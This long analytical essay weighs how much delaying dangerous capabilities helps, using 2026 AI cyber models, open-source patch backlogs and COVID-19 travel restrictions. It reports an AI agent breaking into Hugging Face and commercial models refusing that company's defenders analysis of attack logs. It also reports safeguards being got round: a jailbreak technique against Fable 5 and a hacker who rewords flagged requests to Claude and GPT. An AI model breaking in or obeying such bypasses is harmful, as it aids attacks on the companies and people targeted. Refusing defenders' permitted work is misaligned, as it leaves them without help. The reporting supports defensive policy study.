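Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large enrichment plants, but eventually anyone with enough land would be a suspect, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Misuse by terrorists and criminals usually depends on a fixed capability, so she expects restrictions to become more intrusive and less effective the longer they last.

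She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is to delay the capability's spread, for instance by keeping new models private for a while, as most leading companies already do. Epoch AI put the resulting gap in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. The second is to give earlier warning, through forecasts and through tests of what models can help people do. With a gap of 6 months and a defensive lead time of 18, a warning 6 months before the capability appears shortens the unprotected period from 12 months to 6, just as a 6-month delay would. Unlike a delay, a warning doesn't keep the capability from legitimate users, but defenders have to trust a forecast enough to spend money on it. Bernardi and colleagues mention two American research agencies that did so, paying for stronger defences in anticipation of AI tools that find software flaws.

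A longer buffer also has drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, point out that it keeps useful models from most people and makes it hard for outsiders to check what developers say about them. They argue that the time is wasted unless someone decides which defenders need help first, turns the models into tools those defenders can use, and gets the tools to them. A hospital, for example, needs staff who can supervise the tool and fit it into the hospital's systems without disrupting care.

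### Kinds of protection

Much of the preparation needs no AI. Bernardi and colleagues use the term adaptation for measures that reduce the harm from a capability without changing how far it spreads, and they distinguish three kinds. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive. For example, countries can cooperate to prosecute people who attack infrastructure. Defence stops an attempted attack from succeeding, and infrastructure operators can do this by finding and repairing flaws. Remedy limits the damage when an attack succeeds, and hospitals can prepare for this by installing backup power.

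In the hospital example, avoidance lowers the attack rate, defence raises the share with protection, and remedy lowers the damage per attack. Total damage is the product of the attack rate, the unprotected share and the damage per attack, so halving each would cut it to an eighth. Several mediocre measures can therefore work well together, and some can start very early. A backup generator helps in any power failure, so a hospital can buy one before anyone knows what the next model will be able to do.

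The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan prefer defences to restrictions on AI companies. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that restrictions rely on a single chokepoint and could fail if someone found a cheaper way to train models. For biological attacks, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which help whether or not the attacker used AI. They admit that governments have neglected this work. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies almost alone. Bernardi and colleagues are also cautious about how quickly society will respond, noting that it took decades to act on smoking after the harms were widely understood. If governments prepare for AI at that pace, a buffer of a few months will hardly help.

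### The case for holding on longer

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts much more weight on restricting access. It recommends that governments track advanced chips, help companies protect model weights from theft, and push companies to block malicious use. It also proposes an international ban on publishing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist, because nobody can recall the copies once they are published.

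Their main reason is that attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure. A new virus copies itself while researchers are still looking for a treatment. Infrastructure software can remain unrepaired for years or even decades, because the system has to run without interruption or its developer has gone out of business. In such cases defences need a very long lead time, and each extra month of delay prevents nearly a full month of attacks.

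The two sides are therefore mostly arguing about different quantities. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that L is long, and Toner argues that nobody can make G long. Both could be right, in which case the unprotected period will be long under either policy. Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and say it gives governments time to build resilience, though Toner reads their proposal as an attempt to prevent the spread of these capabilities indefinitely. In practice, they disagree about how much intrusion a longer delay justifies. The case for accepting more intrusion is stronger for engineered diseases than for most software, where many users can install a repair within weeks.

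Toner also has doubts about her own strategy. She is pessimistic about our chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, amid economic and political turmoil. A new technique might also suddenly make widely available models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She is even less hopeful about loss of control over AI systems, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. There may also be no buffer against loss of control if building the system is itself dangerous.

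### When lead time doesn't help

If defenders start work only after the first attack, a delay doesn't shorten the unprotected period. If defences take 18 months to put in place, that period lasts 18 months whether attackers obtain the capability in month 6 or month 30. This is a realistic worry, because Murphy and Stone find that trailing-edge firms generally wait for a successful attack before spending much more on security.

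Extra time also doesn't help defenders who need the capability being withheld. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that high prices, missing infrastructure or another country's export decision can cut a country's defenders off from the best models while its adversaries use similar ones. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's response team asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team had to run an open-weight model on its own machines. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses this case to show how safeguards can slow defenders down in an emergency.

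Giving selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is a partial solution. Commey calculates the chance that a defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model's public release. If defenders finish at a rate m per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate s per year, and the early-access period lasts τ years, the chance is

m / (m + s) · (1 − e^(−(m + s)τ)).

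If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start works only 11 percent of the time, and a longer one hardly helps. If defenders need about five months and attackers about thirteen, the same head start works 70 percent of the time. Withholding a model can delay defenders more than attackers, since a foreign intelligence agency may be able to steal the model or build its own, while a small hospital can't. But withholding still slows down amateurs who have no other source, so the delay to defenders is not by itself an argument for releasing every model.

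Some threats may have no defence. Hendrycks and colleagues mention mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms with reversed molecular structures that might evade the immune system. Leading researchers have called for a halt to their development. If nobody can find a defence against them, delaying their creation would only postpone the harm.

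## Software security: what defenders did with the time in 2026

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave selected defenders a head start. Outsiders can estimate roughly how long it lasted and how much the defenders repaired. Large companies fixed many flaws in their own products, but the number of reported but unrepaired flaws grew in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers.

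### Nine weeks of restricted access

The restricted access began on 7 April with about 50 partners. On 2 June, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company still lacked the safeguards it wanted before releasing such models generally.

A week later, Anthropic released such a model to the public. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model of the same class, with safeguards that pass requests on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company set these safeguards cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests. A small group of defenders got the same underlying model, called Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarks on how quickly the company went from finding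 no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release, which took nine weeks.

Soon after the release, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The US government then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. The controls lasted 19 days, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Both models returned on 1 July, and Fable 5 had a new filter that Anthropic said blocked the technique over 99 percent of the time. With the filter, Fable 5 also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

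Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos-level models. The suspension cut defenders off from Mythos 5 and, if Anthropic is correct, kept little from attackers. The government let some US infrastructure operators use the model again shortly before it lifted the controls.

At least one rival was close behind Mythos Preview from the start. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

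By August, four publicly released closed models (usable only through their developers) had completed the attack, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, but the public versions have them. So within about four months, anyone could use a model of roughly this ability, though they would have to get around the safeguards to get help with an attack.

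### How far behind the open-weight models were

Safeguards on closed models protect much less once attackers can download an equally good open-weight model and remove the safeguards from their own copy. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

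AISI measured the lag by matching each open-weight model with a closed model that did about as well and comparing their release dates. It used 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw in a website. The easiest were meant for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

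AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also lack active defenders, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. Because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, the real lag may be slightly shorter.

The main difficulty with this method is that it relies on past releases. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before the large jump in April, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat that jump. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November.

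The next leading open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In the joint test by AISI and CAISI, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, about three months after the first closed model did. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reported.

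Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. The evaluators gave it 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models did so for about 20 flaws on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that closed models did clearly better on the hardest tests, though the gap may be shrinking on some long tasks.

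If open-weight models lag by 6 to 7 months, as Epoch AI estimated in October, one would match Mythos Preview in October or November. The estimates of this lag use different tests, so they don't show whether it is still shrinking.

The same lag also leaves a larger gap in capability when AI improves faster. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model 4 to 7 months behind the best can handle tasks about a half to a third as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. By 1 December, two newer models had solved a much harder simulated network with better security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Defenders who finish preparing for open-weight models as good as Mythos Preview will therefore soon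 have to prepare for better ones.

### What defenders found and fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and several said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, according to Anthropic. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches (software repairs).

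Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By the same date, it had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain these projects, and they had patched 75. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for all levels of severity. Anthropic (2026) published the corresponding figures for 2 November:

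| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Anthropic sent about 650 reports a month over this period, while maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month.

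In May, Anthropic expected many more patches soon because most of its reports were recent. By November, that was a much weaker explanation for the missing patches. Even if every patch had fixed a flaw reported by 22 May, almost a thousand of those early reports would still have lacked a patch more than five months later. Some were surely false alarms, since Anthropic had sent most of them unchecked at the maintainers' request. Anthropic may also have missed patches that maintainers released without announcing them.

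VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, was harsher. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 37,966 findings with only 217 fixes, 15 more than in early September, and calls this a "staggering failure".

Both 217 and 37,966 appear in Anthropic's records, but comparing them makes the result look worse than it was. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings. Anthropic's own count of patched flaws is 629. Most of the 37,966 are unchecked candidates that nobody has reported yet, so maintainers could not have fixed them. It is fairer to compare the number of fixes with the 5,087 reported flaws.

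Cornelißen adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. The ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one release already exceed the 217, so that figure is far too low. The right number is unknown because nobody outside the companies can check how many of the partners' 10,000 serious flaws have a patch.

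VulnCheck's criticism of the quality of the findings is stronger. Anthropic says 94.2 percent of the findings that outside security firms reviewed were real flaws. That figure covers only 17 percent of the candidates, and it includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. In the ledger, VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

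Results were also poor for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't security flaws and 6 were minor, but he had to work through the false alarms too. One project can't show how good the reports are in general, and curl may have had fewer serious flaws left than most.

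The ledger covers only a small part of the repairs made in 2026. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in October alone (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Epoch AI found a spike in the number of flaws disclosed by 21 major organisations. It attributes some of the increase to easier discovery, though there may be other causes.

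### Why repairs fell behind

Before Mythos Preview, finding flaws limited how fast people could make software safer. Now the limit is the human work that follows. A security firm has to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge how serious it is, and write a report. Anthropic hired six firms to do this and still calls human review "the rate limiting step". By November, more than 13,000 of the suspected flaws on its May list had neither been through outside review nor gone directly to a maintainer. Many of these are probably minor, because Anthropic puts the most serious ones first.

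Skipping the review leaves maintainers to check the reports themselves. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own project and check the results. By then, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. A maintainer who knows the code may spot a false alarm faster than an outside firm, but the AI's severity ratings aren't a reliable guide to what to check first. In one comparison that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings high or critical, whereas maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

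Maintainers were already short of time, and many are volunteers. In May, they took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. They also had to deal with many poor AI-written reports from other people. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public posts, because it receives so many. This saves the maintainers work, but attackers can also read the posts.

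Companies patch their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product for business customers, those customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as the maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic says this is largely because companies fixing their own code don't have to coordinate with volunteers. It has begun supporting a project that helps maintainers process reports, and OpenAI started a similar effort in June with the security firm Trail of Bits.

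Disclosure conventions add another delay. The person who finds a flaw keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. This gives users time to install the patch before attackers learn about the flaw. The delay works only if attackers don't find the flaw themselves in the meantime, and a good open-weight model makes it more likely that they will.

Installing patches takes longer still. Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. They have the most reason to hurry with these flaws, so they may well be slower with others. Anthropic says that a large share of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices.

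Attackers can work much faster than that, as the Firefox example in the previous section shows. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of faster attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) says that AI is shortening the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it.

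On these figures, defenders need roughly three and a half months of lead time, with two weeks for the patch and three months for installation. That is slightly less than the shortest estimate of the open-weight lag. If a flaw first waits five months for review, the total is more than eight months, which is longer than any 2026 estimate of the lag.

### What attackers did

On 3 November, the NCSC warned that Britain might face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, though experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

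*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs are designed to test network security. Their AI agents search for weaknesses, try to exploit them and learn immediately from failures. Attackers ran them on cheap open-weight models or bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers. One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

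The NCSC's two statements can both be true because they concern different weaknesses. The first was about newly discovered software flaws. The second was about attacks in which none of the weaknesses was new, and some were as simple as a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection to a company's systems. The AI tools did nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do, but they were faster, cheaper and more thorough. They were also easy to detect, although the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

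The NCSC concluded that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. That is encouraging only if organisations follow the advice, and most British businesses have no policy of installing updates within two weeks. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

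Uren had argued in June that withholding the best models no longer made much difference. He described a hacker with limited skills who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two models from late 2025. The hacker often gave only vague instructions and claimed to have permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker was able to continue by rewording them. Uren thought the same hacker could now use an open-weight model on his own computer.

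He is right about ordinary hacking. Neither withholding Mythos Preview nor patching open-source code stops an attacker from using a forgotten access key. But his argument is weaker for attacks that need new exploits. Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models at those attacks a month later, so a delay can still matter for them, even while simpler attacks become more common.

### What the delay itself changed

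We can't measure the effect of the delay directly, because we can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Comparing attacks before and after the delay is a poor substitute, so even a quiet summer wouldn't have shown that the delay worked. Attacks have risen since September, about when open-weight models were expected to catch up, based on the measured lag. That rise doesn't show that the delay failed, because the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with tools that didn't need a model as good as Mythos Preview.

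It is also hard to learn much from how rarely attackers used the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. This could mean that the danger was exaggerated, as VulnCheck thinks, or that people patched the flaws in time. The number also leaves out undetected attacks and the many reported flaws that aren't in the catalogue yet.

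Comparing partners with other organisations wouldn't settle the question either. Anthropic chose partners whose software was especially important, and many have large security teams. The partners might have done better than others even without special access, or suffered more attacks because they are more attractive targets.

Mozilla could have found its 271 flaws with Mythos Preview even if everyone had received the model on the same day. The delay helped only by letting Mozilla work on the flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. With GPT-5.5 close behind, how much this helped depended partly on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

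Other defenders would have found some of these flaws anyway. In June, VulnCheck described a flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts internet traffic. Another security company had found the flaw and helped fix it well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's project deserves less credit where such overlaps occur. If other defenders can find these flaws without Mythos Preview, attackers may be able to as well, which makes slow patching more dangerous.

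A better test would follow individual flaws. Once open-weight models are as good as Mythos Preview, researchers could check how often attackers exploit flaws that maintainers knew about but hadn't patched. If attackers often do, the patches that maintainers finished in time probably prevented attacks. If they rarely do, the extra months mattered less than Anthropic hoped.

The best-supported conclusion so far is that, for open-source software, paying for more reviewers and maintainers would probably do more good than withholding the model for a few more months. At about 100 patches a month, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open in November, even if no new ones arrived. Some of those reports need no patch, but the backlog is still large.

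## Pandemics: holding off infection until protection exists

The effects of delay are easier to compare in epidemics than in software security, because the same virus reaches different places at different times and governments count the deaths. Closing Wuhan delayed COVID-19's arrival in other Chinese cities by about three days, while New Zealand held off mass infection for about two years.

### Why the vaccine date matters

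Suppose a new virus infects 100,000 people a month for six months and then dies out because too few people can still catch it. A vaccine that protects everyone arrives in month 12. If the outbreak starts at once, 600,000 people catch the virus. If it starts three or six months later, the total is the same, because the outbreak is over by the time the vaccine arrives. With a nine-month delay it falls to 300,000, and with a twelve-month delay to zero. The first six months of delay only postpone infections, while each of the next six prevents 100,000 of them.

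In the earlier example of hackers attacking hospitals, the first months of delay were the most valuable. Hackers can attack year after year, so a later start means fewer attacks. An epidemic, however, ends when it runs out of people to infect, so a slightly later start only postpones the same epidemic.

Protection arrives gradually. Vaccination takes months, and vaccinated people can still catch the virus, though they are much less likely to die. Treatment also improves before a vaccine exists. By June 2020, a British trial had shown that the steroid dexamethasone worked against COVID-19, so a severely ill patient had a better chance of surviving in July than in March. But delaying a whole wave of infections doesn't lower its peak, so it relieves hospitals only if they use the time to add beds and staff.

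### Why travel restrictions usually gain only weeks

Suppose infections abroad double every T days and a country stops a share c of incoming travellers. The number of infected arrivals then reaches any given level later by

T · log₂(1 / (1 − c))

days. Early in the COVID-19 epidemic, infections doubled about every 4.2 days. The second column of results shows the gain if other measures make the virus spread half as fast:

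| Share of travel stopped | Days gained, doubling every 4.2 days | Days gained, doubling every 8.4 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 8 |
| 90% | 14 | 28 |
| 99% | 28 | 56 |
| 99.9% | 42 | 84 |

Stopping nine in ten travellers gains only two weeks because infections abroad grow tenfold in that time.

More detailed models of influenza give similar results. *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza*, a systematic review, cites an estimate that stopping 90 percent of air travel would delay a pandemic's arrival in Britain by one to two weeks, and stopping 99.9 percent by up to two months. In *Delaying the International Spread of Pandemic Influenza*, Cooper, Pitman and colleagues (2006) fitted a model to data from the 1968–69 pandemic and applied it to 105 cities with modern air traffic. Even with 99.9 percent of flights from affected cities suspended, most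 cities had little chance of escaping the pandemic. Delays of six months or more were common only if the authorities acted after just the first few cases. They concluded that achievable delays were short compared with the time needed to build up vaccine stocks.

*The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza* (Caley, Becker and Philp, 2007) was more hopeful, finding that severe travel restrictions could gain several months in favourable conditions if the country where the pandemic began also slowed its spread. *Modeling the impact of air, sea, and land travel restrictions*, a study of Hong Kong, likewise found that restrictions might gain enough time to produce a vaccine if they covered 99 percent of travellers and were combined with antiviral drugs and hospital care.

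A delay can even increase the number of infections. Epstein, Goedecke and colleagues (2007), in *Controlling Pandemic Flu*, simulated influenza in 155 large cities, cutting travel to and from each city by 95 percent once it had 1,000 cases. For a pandemic that starts in Hong Kong on 1 January, the average number of infections in these cities was:

| Time since the start | No restrictions | Travel cut by 95% |
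|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 194 million | 82 million |
| 12 months | 294 million | 331 million |
| End of the pandemic | 358 million | 392 million |

After six months the restrictions look like a great success, but in the end 33 million more people catch the virus than would have without them. The delay pushes some outbreaks into winter, when influenza spreads more easily. If the pandemic starts in July instead, the restrictions hardly change the final total.

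When the pandemic began in Hong Kong, the travel restrictions delayed the first infected traveller's arrival in the United States from day 18 to day 31. They gained no time when it began in London in January, because the first infected traveller arrived within six days. Epstein and colleagues still thought restrictions worthwhile, provided people used the delay to vaccinate or reduce contact.

### The Wuhan travel ban

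On 23 January 2020 the Chinese government stopped transport in and out of Wuhan, the city of 11 million people where COVID-19 was first reported. In *The effect of travel restrictions*, Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) simulated the epidemic with and without the ban. Their model divided the world into more than 3,200 areas and used data on flights and ground travel between them. They calibrated it to the cases that other countries had found among travellers.

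The ban delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days. It came too late to do more, since about 7,500 people outside Wuhan had already caught the virus, by the model's estimate. Exports of cases from China fell by 77 percent at first, but in the model they grew again after two to three weeks as the virus spread in other Chinese cities.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days*, instead used case reports to compare the dates on which Chinese cities reported their first case before and after the ban. They allowed for each city's location, population and number of travellers from Wuhan. The ban delayed the virus's arrival by 2.9 days on average and gave more than 130 cities extra time to prepare.

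Acting early seems to have helped. The 125 cities that imposed controls before finding a case reported an average of 13 cases in the first week of their outbreaks, compared with about 21 in the 171 cities that started later. The early cities may have differed in other ways, and Tian and colleagues warn that their study was not a controlled experiment.

They also estimated how many confirmed cases there would have been outside Wuhan by 19 February:

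| Measures | Confirmed cases outside Wuhan |
|---|---|
| None | 744,000 |
| Wuhan travel ban only | 202,000 |
| National emergency measures only | 199,000 |
| Both | 28,000 |

The estimate for the ban alone is hard to reconcile with a three-day delay. If infections double every 4.2 days, reducing 744,000 cases to 202,000 takes a delay of about eight days. The ban may also have reduced the number of infected people who reached each city after the first one arrived, but the three-day figure is more reliable than these totals.

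The finding that the two kinds of measure work better together is more convincing because Chinazzi and colleagues found the same with a different model. With travel to and from mainland China down by 90 percent, other countries would still have detected 35 imported cases a day by 1 March. If transmission had also fallen by a quarter, they would have detected five a day.

### What other countries did with the time

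Other countries had a few extra weeks to prepare. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* cites a model in which restrictions on travel from China delayed the virus's arrival by 11 days in Africa and 9 in South America. On 30 January, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency, and its expert committee said countries could still interrupt the spread if they found and isolated cases quickly.

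Most governments did not use the time before COVID-19 reached them to prepare. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response called February 2020 "a lost month" in *COVID-19* (2021), its international review of the response. It thought that most governments had underestimated the threat and didn't know how to respond, and that waiting to see what happened looked cheaper than acting.

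A few weeks' delay couldn't solve the shortage of masks and protective suits, which the WHO warned in early February would take four to six months to arrive. Testing, contact tracing and isolation could start much sooner, and several Asian countries quickly adapted plans they had made after the SARS epidemic of 2003. Vaccine developers also used the time well. By 20 January, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) had begun funding some of the first candidates.

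Hallett, the chair of Britain's Covid-19 inquiry, also called February a lost month in her *Module 2 Report* (2025). She cited evidence that locking down a week earlier in March would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. That estimate only covers deaths up to 1 July 2020. Some of the people saved might have caught the virus and died in the autumn, before vaccination began in December, so the earlier lockdown could have prevented fewer deaths in the long run.

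### Two years behind closed borders

Australia and New Zealand held off mass infection until they had vaccinated most people. Both required arriving travellers to spend 14 days in supervised quarantine and used lockdowns when the virus got through. New Zealand kept its border at the strictest level of closure for 709 days, until February 2022.

Excess deaths before mass vaccination differed widely between countries. *Lessons learned and lessons missed* compares deaths over 52 weeks before mass vaccination in 40 industrialised countries and US states with the number expected without the pandemic. Deaths were 3 to 6 percent below the expected number in Australia, New Zealand and Iceland. They were 15 to 20 percent above it in England and Wales, Italy and Spain, and at least 20 percent above it in the United States, Poland, Czechia and Slovakia.

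Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, compared 193 countries over 2020 and 2021. Adjusted for age, deaths in Australia and New Zealand averaged 6 per 100,000 people fewer than expected. Western Europe had 27 more than expected, the United States and Canada 69 more, and Central Europe 141 more.

These comparisons end before the virus had spread widely in New Zealand, so they can't show whether the deaths were avoided or only postponed. Plank, Senanayake and Lyon (2025), in *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand*, count deaths through 2023, nearly two years after the border reopened. Over four years, they found 2,849 excess deaths, 2.0 percent more than expected, compared with close to 10 percent in many similar countries. At 10 percent, New Zealand would have had about 14,000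 excess deaths, so most of the postponed deaths never happened.

The exact number is uncertain. An earlier estimate was lower, at 0.7 percent, but a new census then showed that the country had fewer old people than statisticians had thought, which reduced the number of expected deaths. The result also depends on the years used as the baseline. With different baselines, Plank and colleagues got results from 316 fewer deaths than expected to 4,073 more, but even the highest figure is only about 3 percent.

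*Long-term mortality study highlights effectiveness of New Zealand COVID-19 public health measures*, from the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand, reports no substantive rebound in deaths from other causes after the country gave up elimination in December 2021. A rebound would have suggested that people who escaped COVID-19 were dying of other causes soon afterwards.

Hong Kong also kept deaths very low in 2020 and 2021, but a large epidemic followed in 2022 (Xin, Law and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths*). Delaying infection until a vaccine exists helps only the people who get vaccinated, and many of the city's oldest residents were still unvaccinated, though vaccines had been available for about a year.

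New Zealand was also somewhat lucky with the timing. A virus can become more dangerous while a country waits, but the Omicron variant, which was spreading when the border reopened, was less severe than earlier variants. Hallett warns that the consequences in Britain would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as those variants, or if vaccines had worked less well.

### What the closures cost

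Boyd and colleagues found no consistent link between border restrictions and economic growth across all countries. Among the richest third, countries with long closures grew more slowly than those with short ones, but in Oceania, islands with longer closures grew faster. GDP also doesn't measure much of the harm border restrictions do, such as separating families or preventing citizens from returning home. According to Hallett, Britain's lockdowns disrupted children's lives, delayed diagnoses of other diseases and damaged mental health. A country that eliminates the virus may need fewer lockdowns than one that only slows it, but it has to keep its border restrictions for as long as the delay lasts.

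### Separating delay from other advantages

Australia and New Zealand are rich islands with capable governments, and might have done fairly well even if the virus had spread there early. In the study of 193 countries, islands averaged 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. Longer closures were associated with lower mortality among islands that fully closed their borders, but hardly at all among other countries. The link among islands was no longer statistically significant once Boyd and colleagues controlled for government corruption, though they could do this for only 19 islands.

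Iceland is also a reason for caution, because it had fewer deaths than expected in 2020 without fully closing its border or trying to eliminate the virus. A good health system and public cooperation can reduce deaths without delaying infection for long.

The timing of deaths within New Zealand is better evidence. The country was just as rich, remote and well governed in 2022 as in 2020, but excess deaths rose when COVID-19 deaths did, so those advantages alone don't explain why deaths were lower earlier. By 2022, most people were vaccinated and the virus was milder. The delay probably prevented thousands of deaths, but comparisons between countries can't give a precise number, and islands have an advantage that most countries can't copy.

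### Faster vaccines instead of longer delays

The first COVID-19 vaccination outside a trial took place on 8 December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. A country that wanted to vaccinate its people before they caught the virus had to delay infections for at least that long. Developing the vaccine faster would have shortened the delay.

This is the idea behind the 100 Days Mission, an international effort launched in 2021 to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready for large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. In the travel table above, only the most severe restrictions combined with much slower spread gained 84 days. If a vaccine were ready in 100 days, restrictions less strict than New Zealand's would come close to delaying infection long enough, although producing and distributing enough doses would take longer.

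Earlier vaccination could have saved millions more lives. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths. Barnsley and other colleagues (2024) estimated that meeting the 100-day target would have prevented about 8.3 million more, or about 11 million with additional investment in factories and health systems.

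Earlier and faster vaccination can also save lives when it is too late to hold the virus off. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* models Rio de Janeiro, where the virus was already widespread when vaccination began. Starting 30 days earlier and vaccinating about 25 percent faster could together have prevented about 31,700 deaths, or 45 percent of those that would otherwise have followed the start of vaccination.

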